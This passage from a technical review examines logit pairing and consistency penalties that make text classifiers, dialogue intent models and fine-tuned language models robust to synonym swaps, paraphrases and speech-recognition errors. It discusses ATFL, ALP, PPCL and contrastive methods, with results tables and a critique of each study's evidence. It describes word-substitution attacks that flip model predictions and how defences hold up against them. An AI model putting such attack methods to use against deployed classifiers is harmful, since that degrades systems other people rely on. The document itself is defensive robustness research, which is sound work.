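| AG's News, LSTM | 92.6% | 92.0% | 26.5% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 88.0% |
| AG's News, Bi-LSTM | 92.5% | 92.1% | 25.5% | 84.5% | 75.5% | 87.5% |
| DBPedia, CNN | 98.7% | 98.4% | 36.5% | 94.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
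| DBPedia, LSTM | 98.8% | 98.7% | 38.5% | 99.0% | 84.0% | 98.0% |
| DBPedia, Bi-LSTM | 99.0% | 98.6% | 37.0% | 95.0% | 89.5% | 99.0% |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 72.3% | 71.0% | 3.5% | 59.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 75.1% | 74.2% | 5.5% | 62.5% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers, Bi-LSTM | 74.9% | 74.3% | 7.0% | 62.0% | 39.5% | 63.5% |

ATFL had the highest accuracy under attack in eight of the nine cases and lost at most 1.3 points on clean texts. But its lead over the better of the other two defences was often small. On AG's News with a CNN, the lead was two percentage points, or four texts.

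GSA, PWWS and IGA use only the model's outputs, so gradient masking alone can't explain why ATFL resisted them. But these attacks use changes in the model's confidence to guide their search, and pairing trains the model to keep those changes small. An attack may therefore miss a combination of swaps that would succeed.

Wang and colleagues also generated adversarial texts using models trained normally on AG's News, then tested other models on them. Normally trained models scored between 67.5% and 84.5% on texts generated for a different architecture. ATFL scored between 88.0% and 92.0% across all the transferred texts. SEM did about as well, scoring slightly lower on the CNN and slightly higher on the Bi-LSTM.

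### With and without logit pairing

Unlike ordinary training, ATFL trains on texts generated by FGPM and pairs logits. An ablation on AG's News separates the effects of these two changes. The table again lists the lowest accuracy across the five attacks.

| Training loss | CNN | LSTM | Bi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on clean texts | 30.0% | 26.5% | 25.5% |
| Cross-entropy on clean texts, with pairing | 29.0% | 24.0% | 29.0% |
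| Cross-entropy on clean and adversarial texts | 75.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Cross-entropy on clean and adversarial texts, with pairing (ATFL) | 88.0% | 88.0% | 87.5% |

Most of the gain comes from adversarial training. For the CNN, it accounts for 45 of the 58 points and pairing for the other 13. Pairing accounts for 5 of the 61.5 points for the LSTM and 1.5 of the 62 for the Bi-LSTM. Its share of the improvement ranges from 2% to 22% and is largest where adversarial training alone left the most errors. Pairing also lowers accuracy on the full clean test set by 0.5 to 0.7 points.

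Out of 200 test texts, the three gains from pairing amount to 26, 10 and 3 texts. Wang and colleagues also varied λ on the CNN from 0.1 to 0.9, and the lowest accuracy moved between 85.5% and 88.0% with no clear trend. A difference of two points is therefore probably noise, and so is the whole gain on the Bi-LSTM. The gain on the CNN is much larger, and even λ = 0.1 gave most of it. The ablation covers only one dataset, so it doesn't show how much pairing contributed on DBPedia or Yahoo! Answers.

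Pairing without cross-entropy on the adversarial texts hardly helped. Wang and colleagues call this loss TRADES and conclude that some methods that work well for images fail for text. But their version compares logits, whereas Zhang and colleagues' TRADES compares probabilities and uses an attack that maximises the difference between them. Wang and colleagues' version is closer to the reduced form of ALP that kept 88.9% accuracy on MNIST in tests by Mosbach and colleagues. Its failure on text is surprising, because the penalty directly discourages the changes that an attack relies on. The failure may reflect a difference between text and images, as Wang and colleagues suggest, or a problem with the training.

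Clean logit pairing, which trains a model to give similar outputs on unrelated texts, did little better, at 30.0% to 34.5%. Although it had appeared robust on MNIST under weak attacks, it did not on text.

### Attacks with other synonyms

The test attacks very probably used the same synonym sets as FGPM did in training. Wang, Jin and colleagues built one kind of synonym set for all the methods they compared, and the distance limit of 0.5 in the 2021 paper comes from that work. The transfer tests changed the model the attacker used, but apparently not the list of permitted words.

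Giving the attacker and defender the same synonym list is fair for the ablation, since the models with and without pairing trained on the same swaps. But it makes ATFL look safer than it would be in use, because a real attacker can take synonyms from a different thesaurus or a language model. According to Yang, Liu and He, models are much less robust when the defender's and attacker's synonyms differ.

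Results for ASCC, a defence that trains on weighted mixtures of synonyms' vectors, give some idea of how large the drop can be. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, which introduced ASCC in 2021, reports 70.2% accuracy for BERT on film reviews under a genetic attack. In tests by Yang, Wang and He, which used one definition of a synonym throughout, ASCC's accuracy with BERT ranged from 63.1% to 69.5%. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, list it at 19.4% under TextFooler, an attack with its own rules for choosing synonyms. The search method and training details also differ, so the synonyms may not explain the whole drop. Some of TextFooler's swaps are also invalid. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) found that the attack succeeds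 much less often under stricter similarity limits.

### Later evaluations and transformers

Yang, Wang and He, who had all worked on ATFL, tested it again on CNNs and LSTMs with 1,000 texts per dataset. On the film reviews, the CNN trained with ATFL scored 85.0% on clean texts and 63.6% under PWWS, a much larger drop than on AG's News. The reviews average 268 words, against 40 for AG's News, so an attacker has more words to change. A new defence that moves synonyms' vectors closer together scored 81.1% under PWWS and took about as long to train as an undefended model. The comparison did not include adversarial training without pairing.

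Recent papers still use ATFL as a baseline, but apparently without testing it again. Bouri and Saoud (2025) and Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) both give the same accuracies for it as the 2022 paper, to the decimal. The 2026 paper, *S-GBT*, proposes limiting how sharply a model's output can curve as its input changes. It reports 88.6% accuracy for its CNN under PWWS on Yahoo! Answers, compared with 62.5% for ATFL. But the attack was run only on texts that the CNN had already classified correctly, which were 63.3% of the clean texts. Over all texts, the CNN's accuracy under attack would be about 0.633 × 0.886, or 56%, which is lower than ATFL's if the 2022 figure counts every sampled text.

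None of these evaluations tests ATFL on a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models. Yang, Wang and He left ATFL out of their BERT experiments because its developers had not extended it to BERT, and Bouri and Saoud compare eleven other defences on BERT. It is therefore unknown whether pairing helps transformers resist synonym attacks.

*Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitutions Without Performance Sacrifice* (2021) reports that adversarial training without pairing raised BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack by 9 to 22 points on four datasets, to between 33.4% and 48.8%.

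Perturbing word vectors has done better in some tests. Yang, Liu and He found that perturbations from one gradient step and from several steps had the same sign in over 90% of dimensions. They therefore used a single step, started it in the direction found in the previous pass over the data, and used the saved time for more passes. On film reviews, their method raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 24.5% to 70.8%, with no loss on clean texts. The accuracy of undefended BERT depends heavily on the test settings, since *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) measured only 10.3% on the same dataset and attack. On AG's News, their method reached 62.3% under TextFooler but only 26.5% under a white-box attack that uses BERT's gradients to search for word changes.

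## Pairing sentences with their paraphrases in a dialogue system

A synonym swap leaves the other words in place, so each word of the altered text has an obvious counterpart in the original, but a paraphrase can reorder, add or drop words. For example, "Is the snow gone in seattle" can become "the snows gone", which omits the city. Einolghozati and colleagues at Facebook applied logit pairing to paraphrases like this in a model that identifies a request's intent and slots. They also tried data augmentation with paraphrases from the same source, so their results show how much pairing adds to this simpler method.

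### The requests and the test sentences

The data consists of requests about weather and alarms, with 25,000 for training, 3,000 for tuning and 7,000 for testing. There are 11 intents and 7 slots. A request in one of the two domains that the system can't fulfil has its own intent, such as alarm/unsupported. The model is a two-layer Bi-LSTM with one output layer for the intent and another for the slots.

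A prediction counts as correct only if the intent and every slot are right, because one wrong slot can make the system check the wrong city or set the wrong time. Under this strict measure, a model that got each of three independent decisions right 95% of the time would get the whole request right only 86% of the time. The base model scored 87.1% on the ordinary test set, but it could still fail after small changes in wording. For example, it handled "What's the high today in Sydney" correctly but not "What's the high in Portland today".

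To test this weakness systematically, Einolghozati and colleagues generated paraphrases of the test requests in two ways. The first was back-translation, in which they translated each request into Czech or Spanish and back into English, then kept the translation system's five top-ranked candidates. They used Facebook's internal system for both languages and also a public system, Nematus, for Czech. "Restart alarm for school" came back from Spanish as "reboot the alarm for school" and from Nematus as "reboot school alarm". The Spanish paraphrases often added "the" or an "-ing" form, while the Czech ones varied the verbs more.

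The second way to produce paraphrases was a noisy autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a list of numbers and then reconstructs it. Adding noise to the numbers makes the network produce a different sentence, such as "are the roads snowy" from "are the roads icy". These sentences differed more from the originals than those from the translation systems, and more often made no sense. This was because the autoencoder was trained only on the dialogue data, while the translation systems were trained on millions of sentences.

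To save labelling work, the researchers sampled only paraphrases that changed the base model's predicted intent. Two people labelled each one, a third settled disagreements, and they removed meaningless or ambiguous sentences.

The base model scored between 21.4% and 34.2% on these sentences across the four test sets, with an average of 29.2%. If every paraphrase had kept its intent, the score should have been close to zero, because the model changed its prediction on all of them and would have gone wrong wherever it was first right. Einolghozati and colleagues give two possible reasons for the higher score. The paraphrase may have a different intent, as with cancelling and pausing an alarm, or the model may have misclassified the original and got the paraphrase right, which they say rarely happened.

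The correct intent therefore differs from that of the original in roughly 29% of the test sentences. The share may be somewhat higher, because the 29.2% counts only sentences where the model also got every slot right. A model that always gave a paraphrase the same intent as its source would fail on all of these sentences and could score about 70% at most. A model can thus lose points for too much invariance as well as too little. The share of changed intents is probably much lower among the training paraphrases, because nobody selected those for a changed prediction.

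### Matching the intents and the slots

Training minimises cross-entropy on the original sentences plus a pairing term:

$$\frac{\lambda}{P}\sum_{i,k}\Big[L\big(I^{(i)},\tilde I^{(i)}_k\big)+\sum_s L\big(S^{(i)}_s,\tilde S^{(i)}_{k,s}\big)\Big]$$

*I*<sup>(*i*)</sup> stands for the intent logits of sentence *i*, and *S*<sub>*s*</sub><sup>(*i*)</sup> for the logits of its slot *s*. A tilde marks the corresponding logits for the *k*-th paraphrase of sentence *i*. *P* is the number of pairs, and *L* is the mean squared error.

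This method differs from adversarial logit pairing on images in two ways. A translation system generates the paraphrases before training, with no search for the paraphrase that most harms the current model's performance. This makes the method closer to stability training, which pairs images with randomly noisy copies. The loss also has no cross-entropy term for the paraphrases unless the experiment adds data augmentation, so it resembles the reduced form of ALP that Engstrom and colleagues criticised.

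The penalty is also much weaker. Suppose that "When is dusk" has logits (4, 1, 0) for three intents (checking the sunset, finding the weather and one other), and that "When is the sunset" has (1, 3, 0). The squared differences add up to 13, as they did for the cat photograph, and their mean is 4.3. Einolghozati and colleagues multiply the mean by a λ of 0.01, which gives a penalty of 0.043, compared with 6.5 for the photograph. With 11 intents instead of three, the mean would be even smaller.

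Cross-entropy pushes the correct logit for "When is dusk" up by 0.06 and the penalty pushes it down by 0.02, so cross-entropy has the stronger effect, at least until the model becomes very confident. The penalty pushes the correct logit for "When is the sunset" up by 0.02, and nothing opposes it. With a λ this small, pairing mostly moves the paraphrase towards the original.

Slots are harder to pair because this requires knowing which words of the paraphrase correspond to which slots of the original. The researchers used self-training, in which a model trained on the labelled data tags the paraphrases. They then matched slots that had the same label in both sentences, going from left to right.

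Take "Will it rain in Sydney tonight" and the paraphrase "Tonight will it rain in Sydney". If the tags are right, the change in word order does no harm. The original has one location and one datetime, and so does the paraphrase, so "Sydney" is matched with "Sydney" and "tonight" with "Tonight". But suppose the model tags the first word of the paraphrase as a location, with these logits:

| Word | Location | Datetime | No slot |
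|---|---|---|---|
| Original, "Sydney" | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Original, "tonight" | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Paraphrase, "Tonight" | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Paraphrase, "Sydney" | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The paraphrase now seems to have two locations and no datetime. The algorithm pairs the first location in each sentence, which is "Sydney" in the original and "Tonight" in the paraphrase. The penalty then pulls the location logit of "Tonight" up from 3 towards 5 and its datetime logit down from 2 towards 0, which strengthens the mistake. The correct pairing would have pulled both logits the other way. The "Sydney" in the paraphrase and the "tonight" in the original are left unpaired, so the penalty excludes them.

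Two slots with the same label can also swap places. If "the weather in Sydney and Portland" becomes "the weather in Portland and Sydney", the algorithm pairs each city with the other. This does little harm, because both are locations and should have similar logits anyway. Wrong tags are a more serious problem, and Einolghozati and colleagues acknowledge that self-training can reinforce a model's errors. In an earlier study, *Robust Spoken Language Understanding via Paraphrasing* (2018), the neural paraphrasing model sometimes changed the slot words themselves, so it didn't always improve slot tagging.

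The researchers also paired the paraphrases of a sentence with each other, which they say can help on the adversarial test sets. With five paraphrases, five pairs include the original sentence and ten don't, so two thirds of the pairs contain no human-labeled sentence. A paraphrase that changes the meaning then does more damage, because it appears in five of the fifteen pairs instead of one of five.

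### Pairing compared with data augmentation

For data augmentation, the researchers added the paraphrases to the training set, copied each intent label from the original sentence and used self-training to label the slots. They weighted the loss on these sentences by 0.1. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test set, accuracy on each of the four adversarial test sets, and the average across those four. All training paraphrases came from Facebook's translation system.

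| Training | Clean | Czech, Nematus | Czech, Facebook | Spanish, Facebook | Autoencoder | Adversarial average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.1% | 28.4% | 34.2% | 21.4% | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| Ensemble of five baselines | 88.2% | 31.8% | 34.0% | 23.7% | 35.4% | 31.2% |
| Augmentation, Spanish | 86.8% | 36.0% | 41.4% | 41.5% | 37.5% | 39.1% |
| Augmentation, Czech | 86.8% | 37.0% | 50.7% | 32.0% | 36.5% | 39.0% |
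| Augmentation, both languages | 86.4% | 37.1% | 47.4% | 40.8% | 36.0% | 40.3% |
| Clean pairing | 84.9% | 26.5% | 21.3% | 21.1% | 32.3% | 25.3% |
| ALP, Spanish | 84.7% | 36.4% | 35.5% | 45.3% | 31.7% | 37.2% |
| ALP and augmentation, Spanish | 83.8% | 39.4% | 39.5% | 41.6% | 32.8% | 38.3% |
| ALP, with augmentation in both languages | 83.6% | 41.4% | 48.5% | 42.5% | 32.6% | 41.3% |
| The same, with clean pairing | 82.9% | 39.0% | 42.7% | 42.5% | 38.7% | 40.7% |

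Pairing with Spanish paraphrases raised the adversarial average by 8 points over the baseline, without training on intent labels for the paraphrases. However, augmentation with Spanish paraphrases raised it by 9.9 points and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.4 for pairing.

Combining pairing with augmentation in both languages gave the highest adversarial average, 41.3%. Augmentation alone reached 40.3%, so pairing added one point, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points. With only Spanish paraphrases, adding pairing to augmentation lowered the adversarial average from 39.1% to 38.3% and clean accuracy from 86.8% to 83.8%.

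The combination is worthwhile only if enough user requests are phrased like the adversarial sentences. If a share *q* of requests is, pairing gains 1.0 × *q* points and loses 2.8 × (1 − *q*), so it breaks even when *q* is about 74%. Augmentation in both languages gained 11.1 points and lost 0.7, so it breaks even at about 6%. The researchers expected such sentences to be sparse among the paraphrases, so a share of 74% is not realistic.

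The average combines very different results from the test sets. When the researchers added pairing to augmentation in both languages, accuracy rose by 4.3 points on the Nematus paraphrases, 1.1 on Facebook's Czech ones and 1.7 on the Spanish ones, but fell by 3.4 on the autoencoder's paraphrases. The Nematus result is the best evidence for pairing, because the training paraphrases came from a different translation system. Using only Spanish paraphrases gave a similar gain of 3.4 points on that set.

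Pairing did not help on the autoencoder's sentences. Spanish ALP scored 31.7%, below the baseline's 32.8%, although it had the best result of any method on the Spanish paraphrases. Augmentation raised accuracy on the autoencoder's sentences by 3 to 5 points without using the autoencoder in training. Pairing seems to have taught the model to ignore the particular changes that back-translation makes. Similarly, Garg and colleagues found that counterfactual logit pairing worked far better for identity terms that appeared in training than for others.

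The autoencoder's sentences may also have differed in meaning from the originals more often, in which case it would be wrong to train the model to give similar outputs on both. The baseline's fairly high score on these sentences fits this explanation. But the explanation is uncertain, because the baseline scored even higher on Facebook's Czech paraphrases, where Spanish ALP did slightly better than the baseline.

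*On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (2021) tested dialogue models on seven kinds of noise found in real requests. It reports that augmenting the training data with one kind, such as synonyms, can make a model more robust to others.

### The failure of clean pairing

Pairing random sentences, as Kannan and colleagues had done with images, performed very poorly. Einolghozati and colleagues therefore paired only sentences with the same intent and slot labels, which should be much safer to treat as similar. For example, two requests to set an alarm would qualify even if they gave different times. This clean pairing still scored below the baseline on the ordinary test set and all four adversarial sets. On Facebook's Czech paraphrases, the score fell from the baseline's 34.2% to 21.3%.

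Gradient masking may explain the contrast with images. On MNIST, clean logit pairing looked robust because PGD follows gradients, and the penalty made those gradients misleading. The paraphrases here are fixed sentences chosen without using the tested model's gradients, so masking can't improve a method's results and can't account for the gains from augmentation and ALP in the table.

Clean pairing did help in one combination, with ALP and augmentation in both languages, where it raised accuracy on the autoencoder's sentences from 32.6% to 38.7%, the best result on that set. The researchers suggest that the extra regularisation helped the model generalise from back-translated sentences to the autoencoder's. But accuracy on Facebook's Czech paraphrases fell by 5.8 points, and clean accuracy fell further, to 82.9%.

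### Why clean accuracy fell

The researchers suggest that pairing stops the model from using weakly correlated features, which are cues that help to predict the label without determining it. For example, commands such as "set" and "wake me" are probably more common in alarm requests than in questions about the weather, which would make the form of the sentence a useful but unreliable cue. Back-translation often turned commands into statements. If the model must give the same logits before and after that change, it has to rely less on form, and it loses some accuracy on ordinary requests, where the cue was useful. Augmentation only trains the model to predict the right label for both versions, so the model can still use the cue when it is present.

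This is a reasonable hypothesis, and it is consistent with the loss of clean accuracy in many experiments with images. The study doesn't test it, though, and wrongly matched slots could also lower accuracy, since one wrong slot makes the whole request count as an error. Separate figures for intents and slots would help decide between the two explanations, but the study reports only the combined measure.

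The training schedule may have contributed too. For clean pairing, the researchers lowered the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 and trained for 25 epochs (passes over the data) instead of 20. They don't say whether ALP used the same settings, and they report no baseline trained that way. Clean pairing and Spanish ALP lost almost the same amount of clean accuracy (2.2 and 2.4 points), although they pair quite different sentences. A shared schedule could explain the similar losses.

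### Weaknesses of the comparison

All the adversarial sentences are ones on which the base model changed its prediction. This puts the baseline at a disadvantage, because another model with the same overall accuracy might fail on different sentences. The ensemble, which combines five baselines that differ only in random details of training, provides a partial check on this bias. It scored just 2 points higher than the single baseline on average, so most of the failures seem to be common to models of this type, and the bias is probably too small to explain the 10 points gained by augmentation. The bias matters less when comparing augmentation with and without pairing, since neither of those models was used to select the sentences.

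Chance is a bigger problem for that comparison. The study doesn't report confidence intervals, repeated runs or the sizes of the adversarial sets. If each set had 500 sentences, the standard error would be about 2.2 points for one accuracy figure and about 1.1 for the average over four sets, so a one-point gain could easily be due to chance. The loss of accuracy on clean inputs is better established. It is 2.8 points on 7,000 requests, or about 196 more errors, with a standard error of about 0.4 points, though variation between training runs would add to that.

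The results also come from one dataset with two narrow domains, and nobody ran an optimised attack. The adversarial accuracies therefore measure performance on a fixed list of sentences, not in the worst case. Even on this list, the best model got fewer than half the sentences right.

### Errors from speech recognition

Spoken requests provide sentence pairs without any paraphrasing. A speech recogniser may write "by the first item" where a human transcriber writes "buy the first item", as the user said. Ruan, Nechaev and colleagues, in *Towards an ASR error robust Spoken Language Understanding System*, trained intent classifiers for Amazon's Alexa on such pairs. They added to the training loss a KL divergence between the predictions for the recogniser's text and the human transcript, an idea they took from virtual adversarial training.

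One proposed standard counts a model as more robust only if it improves on text with recognition errors and gets no worse on correct transcripts. Logit pairing in the Facebook study would not meet this standard, and augmentation would narrowly miss it.

The experiments compared the penalty with other ways of using the recogniser's text, on an Alexa dataset with a few million requests. The figures are percentage changes in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, relative to a model trained on human transcripts.

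| Training loss | Human transcripts | Recogniser's text |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on both kinds of text | 0 | +1.76% |
| Cross-entropy on the recogniser's text only | −3.76% | +1.41% |
| Cross-entropy on human transcripts, with the KL penalty | +0.88% | +4.41% |

Here the penalty beat augmentation on both kinds of text, the opposite of the Facebook result. Several differences could explain this, though no experiment separates them. Both texts in a pair come from the same utterance, so they are certain to share the user's intent. The penalty applied only to intents, which avoids the problem of matching slots. The dataset was about a hundred times larger, and the test errors came from the recogniser used in training. On ATIS, a small public set of requests about flights, the method raised F1 on the recogniser's text by about 0.4 points, or roughly four of the 893 test requests.

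When a speech recogniser makes an error, the speaker's intent stays the same, but the transcript may no longer show it. In one example from the work discussed below, the command was "turn up" and the recogniser wrote "turn off". Pairing these two would teach the model a mistake, as would pairing a request to cancel an alarm with a request to pause it.

Ruan and colleagues used no penalty for slots. They copied a slot label to the recogniser's text only if the whole slot appeared there unchanged. When the recogniser dropped "york" from "play welcome to new york by taylor swift", they kept the artist label and marked the labels for the song title's words as unknown. The training loss adds up the probabilities of all possible labels for those words, so the model isn't penalised for any particular choice. This is more cautious than matching slots from left to right, which can train the model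 on wrong labels. Slot F1 on the recogniser's text rose by 0.9% to 10.7% in four domains. On human transcripts, it changed by less than 0.4% either way.

*HIT-SCIR at MMNLU-22* (2023), an entry in a multilingual competition, still penalises differences in slot predictions as well as intent predictions. The penalty is the KL divergence, in both directions, between the model's predictions for an utterance and for an altered copy.

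In *ML-LMCL*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) trained two models side by side, one on human transcripts and one on the recogniser's text, and penalised the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their intent predictions. They then removed only the penalty, which isolates its effect better than most of these studies do. Accuracy fell from 89.16% to 88.68% on SLURP, a varied set of commands to a household robot, from 97.21% to 96.83% on ATIS, and from 89.96% to 89.52% on TREC6, a set of questions. *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024) uses the same divergence to fine-tune large language models.

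These figures are averages over five runs, and the drop is nearly the same size on all three datasets. Doubling the batch size did not make up for the missing penalty. The effect is still small, at about 53 of 10,992 test commands on SLURP, three requests on ATIS and two questions on TREC6.

A larger effect appears in work by Kim, Hwang and Jung (2024), in *Contrastive and Consistency Learning for Neural Noisy-Channel Model in Spoken Language Understanding*. A reference network reads the human transcript and learns from the labels. A second network reads the recogniser's text and learns to match the first, with the loss

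$$\lambda_{\text{con}}\,(v_c-\hat v)^2+(1-\lambda_{\text{con}})\,(\log p_c-\log \hat p)^2$$

The *v* terms are the outputs of each network's last linear layer, and the *p* terms are the probabilities each network gives the correct intent. A hat marks the network that takes the recogniser's text as input. If the reference network gives the correct intent a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3, the squared difference of the logarithms is 1.2. The first term closely resembles ALP's penalty, but the reference network keeps learning from the correct transcripts and their labels, so its predictions should stay better than those of the network trained to match it.

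Kim and colleagues compared this loss with cross-entropy on the recogniser's text. They also repeated the comparison after a first training stage that makes the model's internal representations of the two texts more similar. The table gives word error rate as a percentage, calculated by dividing the number of wrong, missing and extra words by the number of words in the correct transcript. Timers is a simpler dataset with only four intents.

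| Dataset and word error rate | Cross-entropy | Consistency loss | First stage, then cross-entropy | First stage, then consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLURP, 24% | 85.19% | 85.95% | 84.92% | 86.22% |
| SLURP, 56% | 70.53% | 72.81% | 71.02% | 73.12% |
| Timers, 15% | 99.97% | 99.88% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Timers, 57% | 99.29% | 99.26% | 99.67% | 99.45% |

On SLURP, the consistency loss raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.3 points, with larger gains when the recogniser made more errors. On Timers, it made no difference or did slightly worse, but accuracy was already close to the maximum. The full method also raised accuracy on correct SLURP transcripts, from 96.30% to 96.99%, so it meets Ruan and colleagues' standard.

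The first comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pairing. The cross-entropy model was fine-tuned only on the recogniser's text, while the consistency loss also uses human transcripts through the reference network. A model trained with cross-entropy on both kinds of text would show how much of the gain comes from the additional data. The final stage of the second comparison has the same problem, but both models had already seen the pairs in the first stage, and the gain on SLURP remained.

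### Intent classification and choosing replies

Some later studies pair a network's internal representations instead of its outputs. In *Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training*, Pan, Hang and colleagues perturbed the word embeddings of the language model RoBERTa with a single gradient step. They trained the model on the clean and perturbed versions of each sentence and added a contrastive loss, which pulls the representations of the two versions together and pushes those of different sentences apart.

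The tests used three sets of intents and included the requests least similar to the training sentences. On these difficult requests, RoBERTa averaged 88.1%. Adversarial training raised this to 88.8%, and adding the contrastive loss raised it further to 90.1%. The contrastive loss therefore contributed nearly twice as much as adversarial training, and it helped on all three datasets, by 1.0 to 1.5 points.

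The test sets are small, and the gain amounts to about 28 of 2,140 requests. Pan and colleagues tried four perturbation sizes for adversarial training alone, but 120 combinations of settings once they had added the contrastive loss, so some of the gain may come from the wider search. The tests measure how well the classifier handles unfamiliar requests, and none involves an attack.

*Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a more recent, negative result. It describes a cache that uses the predicted intent of a request as its key, so paraphrases need to get the same prediction. The researchers used SetFit, a small classifier trained with a contrastive loss. They made three altered copies of each training example by swapping, deleting or repeating words, and penalised the model when a copy and its source received different predictions. On MASSIVE, a benchmark for intent classification,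 accuracy went from 91.56% to 90.92% and consistency from 89.4% to 89.0%, changes the researchers regard as noise. On a harder dataset, consistency fell from 66.5% to 58.8%, and accuracy was only about 21.6% with or without the penalty.

They suggest that SetFit's training already brings sentences with the same intent together, so the penalty adds nothing, and that the altered copies may introduce noise. The second point is plausible, since deleting a word from a short command can remove the word that determines the intent. The experiment added the copies and the penalty together, so it can't show which caused the fall.

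Systems that choose a reply from a list of candidates face a related problem, because many different conversations can call for the same reply. *DialAug* (Poddar, Wang and Reinspach, 2022) trained a ranking model on altered versions of conversations, with and without a contrastive loss. This loss pulls together the representations of the original conversation, the altered one and the correct reply. One of the five alteration methods, ConMix, replaces 30% of the words with words from another conversation.

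The researchers ran every alteration with and without the contrastive loss, so the effect of the loss is easy to see. The table gives the change in the percentage of cases where the model ranked the correct reply first.

| Alteration | Ubuntu V2 | Advising | Ubuntu DSTC7 | Taskmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing early turns | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| Deleting words | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
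| Reordering words | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Replacing words at random | +0.1 | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| ConMix | +0.2 | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.3 |

The loss improved results in 13 of the 20 cases and worsened them in seven, with an average gain of 0.2 points. Many of the changes are no larger than the standard deviations over three runs, which reach 1.4 points on Advising. Poddar and colleagues conclude that contrastive learning improves performance further, but the figures support this only for some alterations, mainly deletion and, outside Taskmaster, ConMix.

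They also tested the models on conversations that they had altered after training. All the models trained on alterations used the contrastive loss here, so these tests don't isolate its effect, but they do show how narrow the resulting robustness can be. On Taskmaster, a set of conversations about cinema tickets, a model trained on conversations without their early turns ranked the correct reply first in 85.7% of cases when such turns were missing, compared with 76.5% for a model trained on unaltered conversations. When the words were out of order instead, the first model scored 74.5% and the second again scored 76.5%.

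## Consistency penalties in large language models

The dialogue models in the previous section computed one set of logits for the intent and one for each word. A large language model instead writes its answer as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. A consistency penalty therefore has to compare two sequences of distributions, and the sequences may differ in length.

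Two answers can also diverge as the model generates them. Each token's distribution depends on the tokens before it, so if the answers differ at the third token, their distributions at the fourth are conditioned on different text. Fine-tuning on labelled data avoids this because the training algorithm supplies the correct answer up to each position, and the model predicts only the next token.

The squared distance between logits is a poor fit for large language models because it weights every token in the vocabulary equally, including the thousands that have almost no chance of appearing. The methods in this section instead compare probabilities, sampled text, internal activations or rates of behaviour.

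### Fine-tuning on intents and slots

*Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* applies a consistency penalty to the same task as the Facebook study. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA language model to write a request's domain, its intent and a slot label for each word. When the model wrote only a list of labels, it had to keep count of the words, and its slot F1 on MASSIVE was 75.7. Numbering the words and labels raised this to 80.5, about the same as a classifier built on BERT.

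Their method, PPCL, uses the loss

$$\lambda_1\,\text{CE}(p,y)+\lambda_2\,\text{CE}(q,y)+\frac{\lambda_3}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\text{JS}(p_j,q_j)$$

Here *y* is the correct answer, *L* is its length in tokens, and *p*<sub>*j*</sub> and *q*<sub>*j*</sub> are the distributions at position *j* for the clean and the perturbed request. The first two terms are cross-entropies, and the third is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence over all positions. Comparing the distributions position by position works when the perturbation only replaces words, because the number and order of words stay the same and the two answers line up.

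A paraphrase may have more or fewer words than the original, so the positions in the two answers may not correspond. In that case, PPCL averages each answer's distributions over all its positions and computes a single divergence between the two averages.

Averaging discards the order of the labels, so it loses track of which label belongs to which word. In "Will it rain in Sydney tonight", the first four words have no slot, "Sydney" is a location and "tonight" is a datetime. Suppose the answer contains only these three labels and the model is certain of each. "Tonight will it rain in Sydney" has the same labels in another order, so the penalty is correctly zero. But it is also zero if the model labels "Tonight" as the location and "Sydney" as the datetime. In the shorter "Rain in Sydney tonight", half the words have no slot instead of two thirds, so the penalty is about 0.014 even if every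 label is right.

When the two answers have the same length, the divergence between the averages is at most the average divergence over positions, so the penalty on the averages is also weaker. Only the cross-entropy on the paraphrase can correct swapped labels, and it depends on slot labels that the researchers transferred automatically from the original request.

### How much the penalty recovers

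The researchers tested PPCL on ATIS, MASSIVE (60 intents) and SNIPS (voice assistant requests with seven intents). They replaced up to three words per request with WordNet synonyms or similar-sounding words, and used another language model to write paraphrases. A similarity filter removed the versions furthest from the original request.

On MASSIVE, sound-alike words reduced LLaMA's intent accuracy from 89.2% to 74.3%, a relative drop of 16.7%. The table shows the relative drops on MASSIVE after different kinds of training. Each smaller set of copies contains 3,000 to 6,000 perturbed requests.

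| Perturbation and task | Clean requests only | Penalty, no labels for copies | Copies with labels | About 50,000 copies with labels | Copies with labels and penalty (PPCL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-alike words, intents | 16.7% | 15.7% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 8.7% |
| Sound-alike words, slots | 40.8% | 32.8% | 18.4% | 19.7% | 15.4% |
| Synonyms, intents | 13.9% | 12.1% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Synonyms, slots | 9.7% | 7.8% | 5.1% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
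| Paraphrases, intents | 8.6% | 7.8% | 5.9% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Paraphrases, slots | 16.1% | 15.1% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 6.4% |

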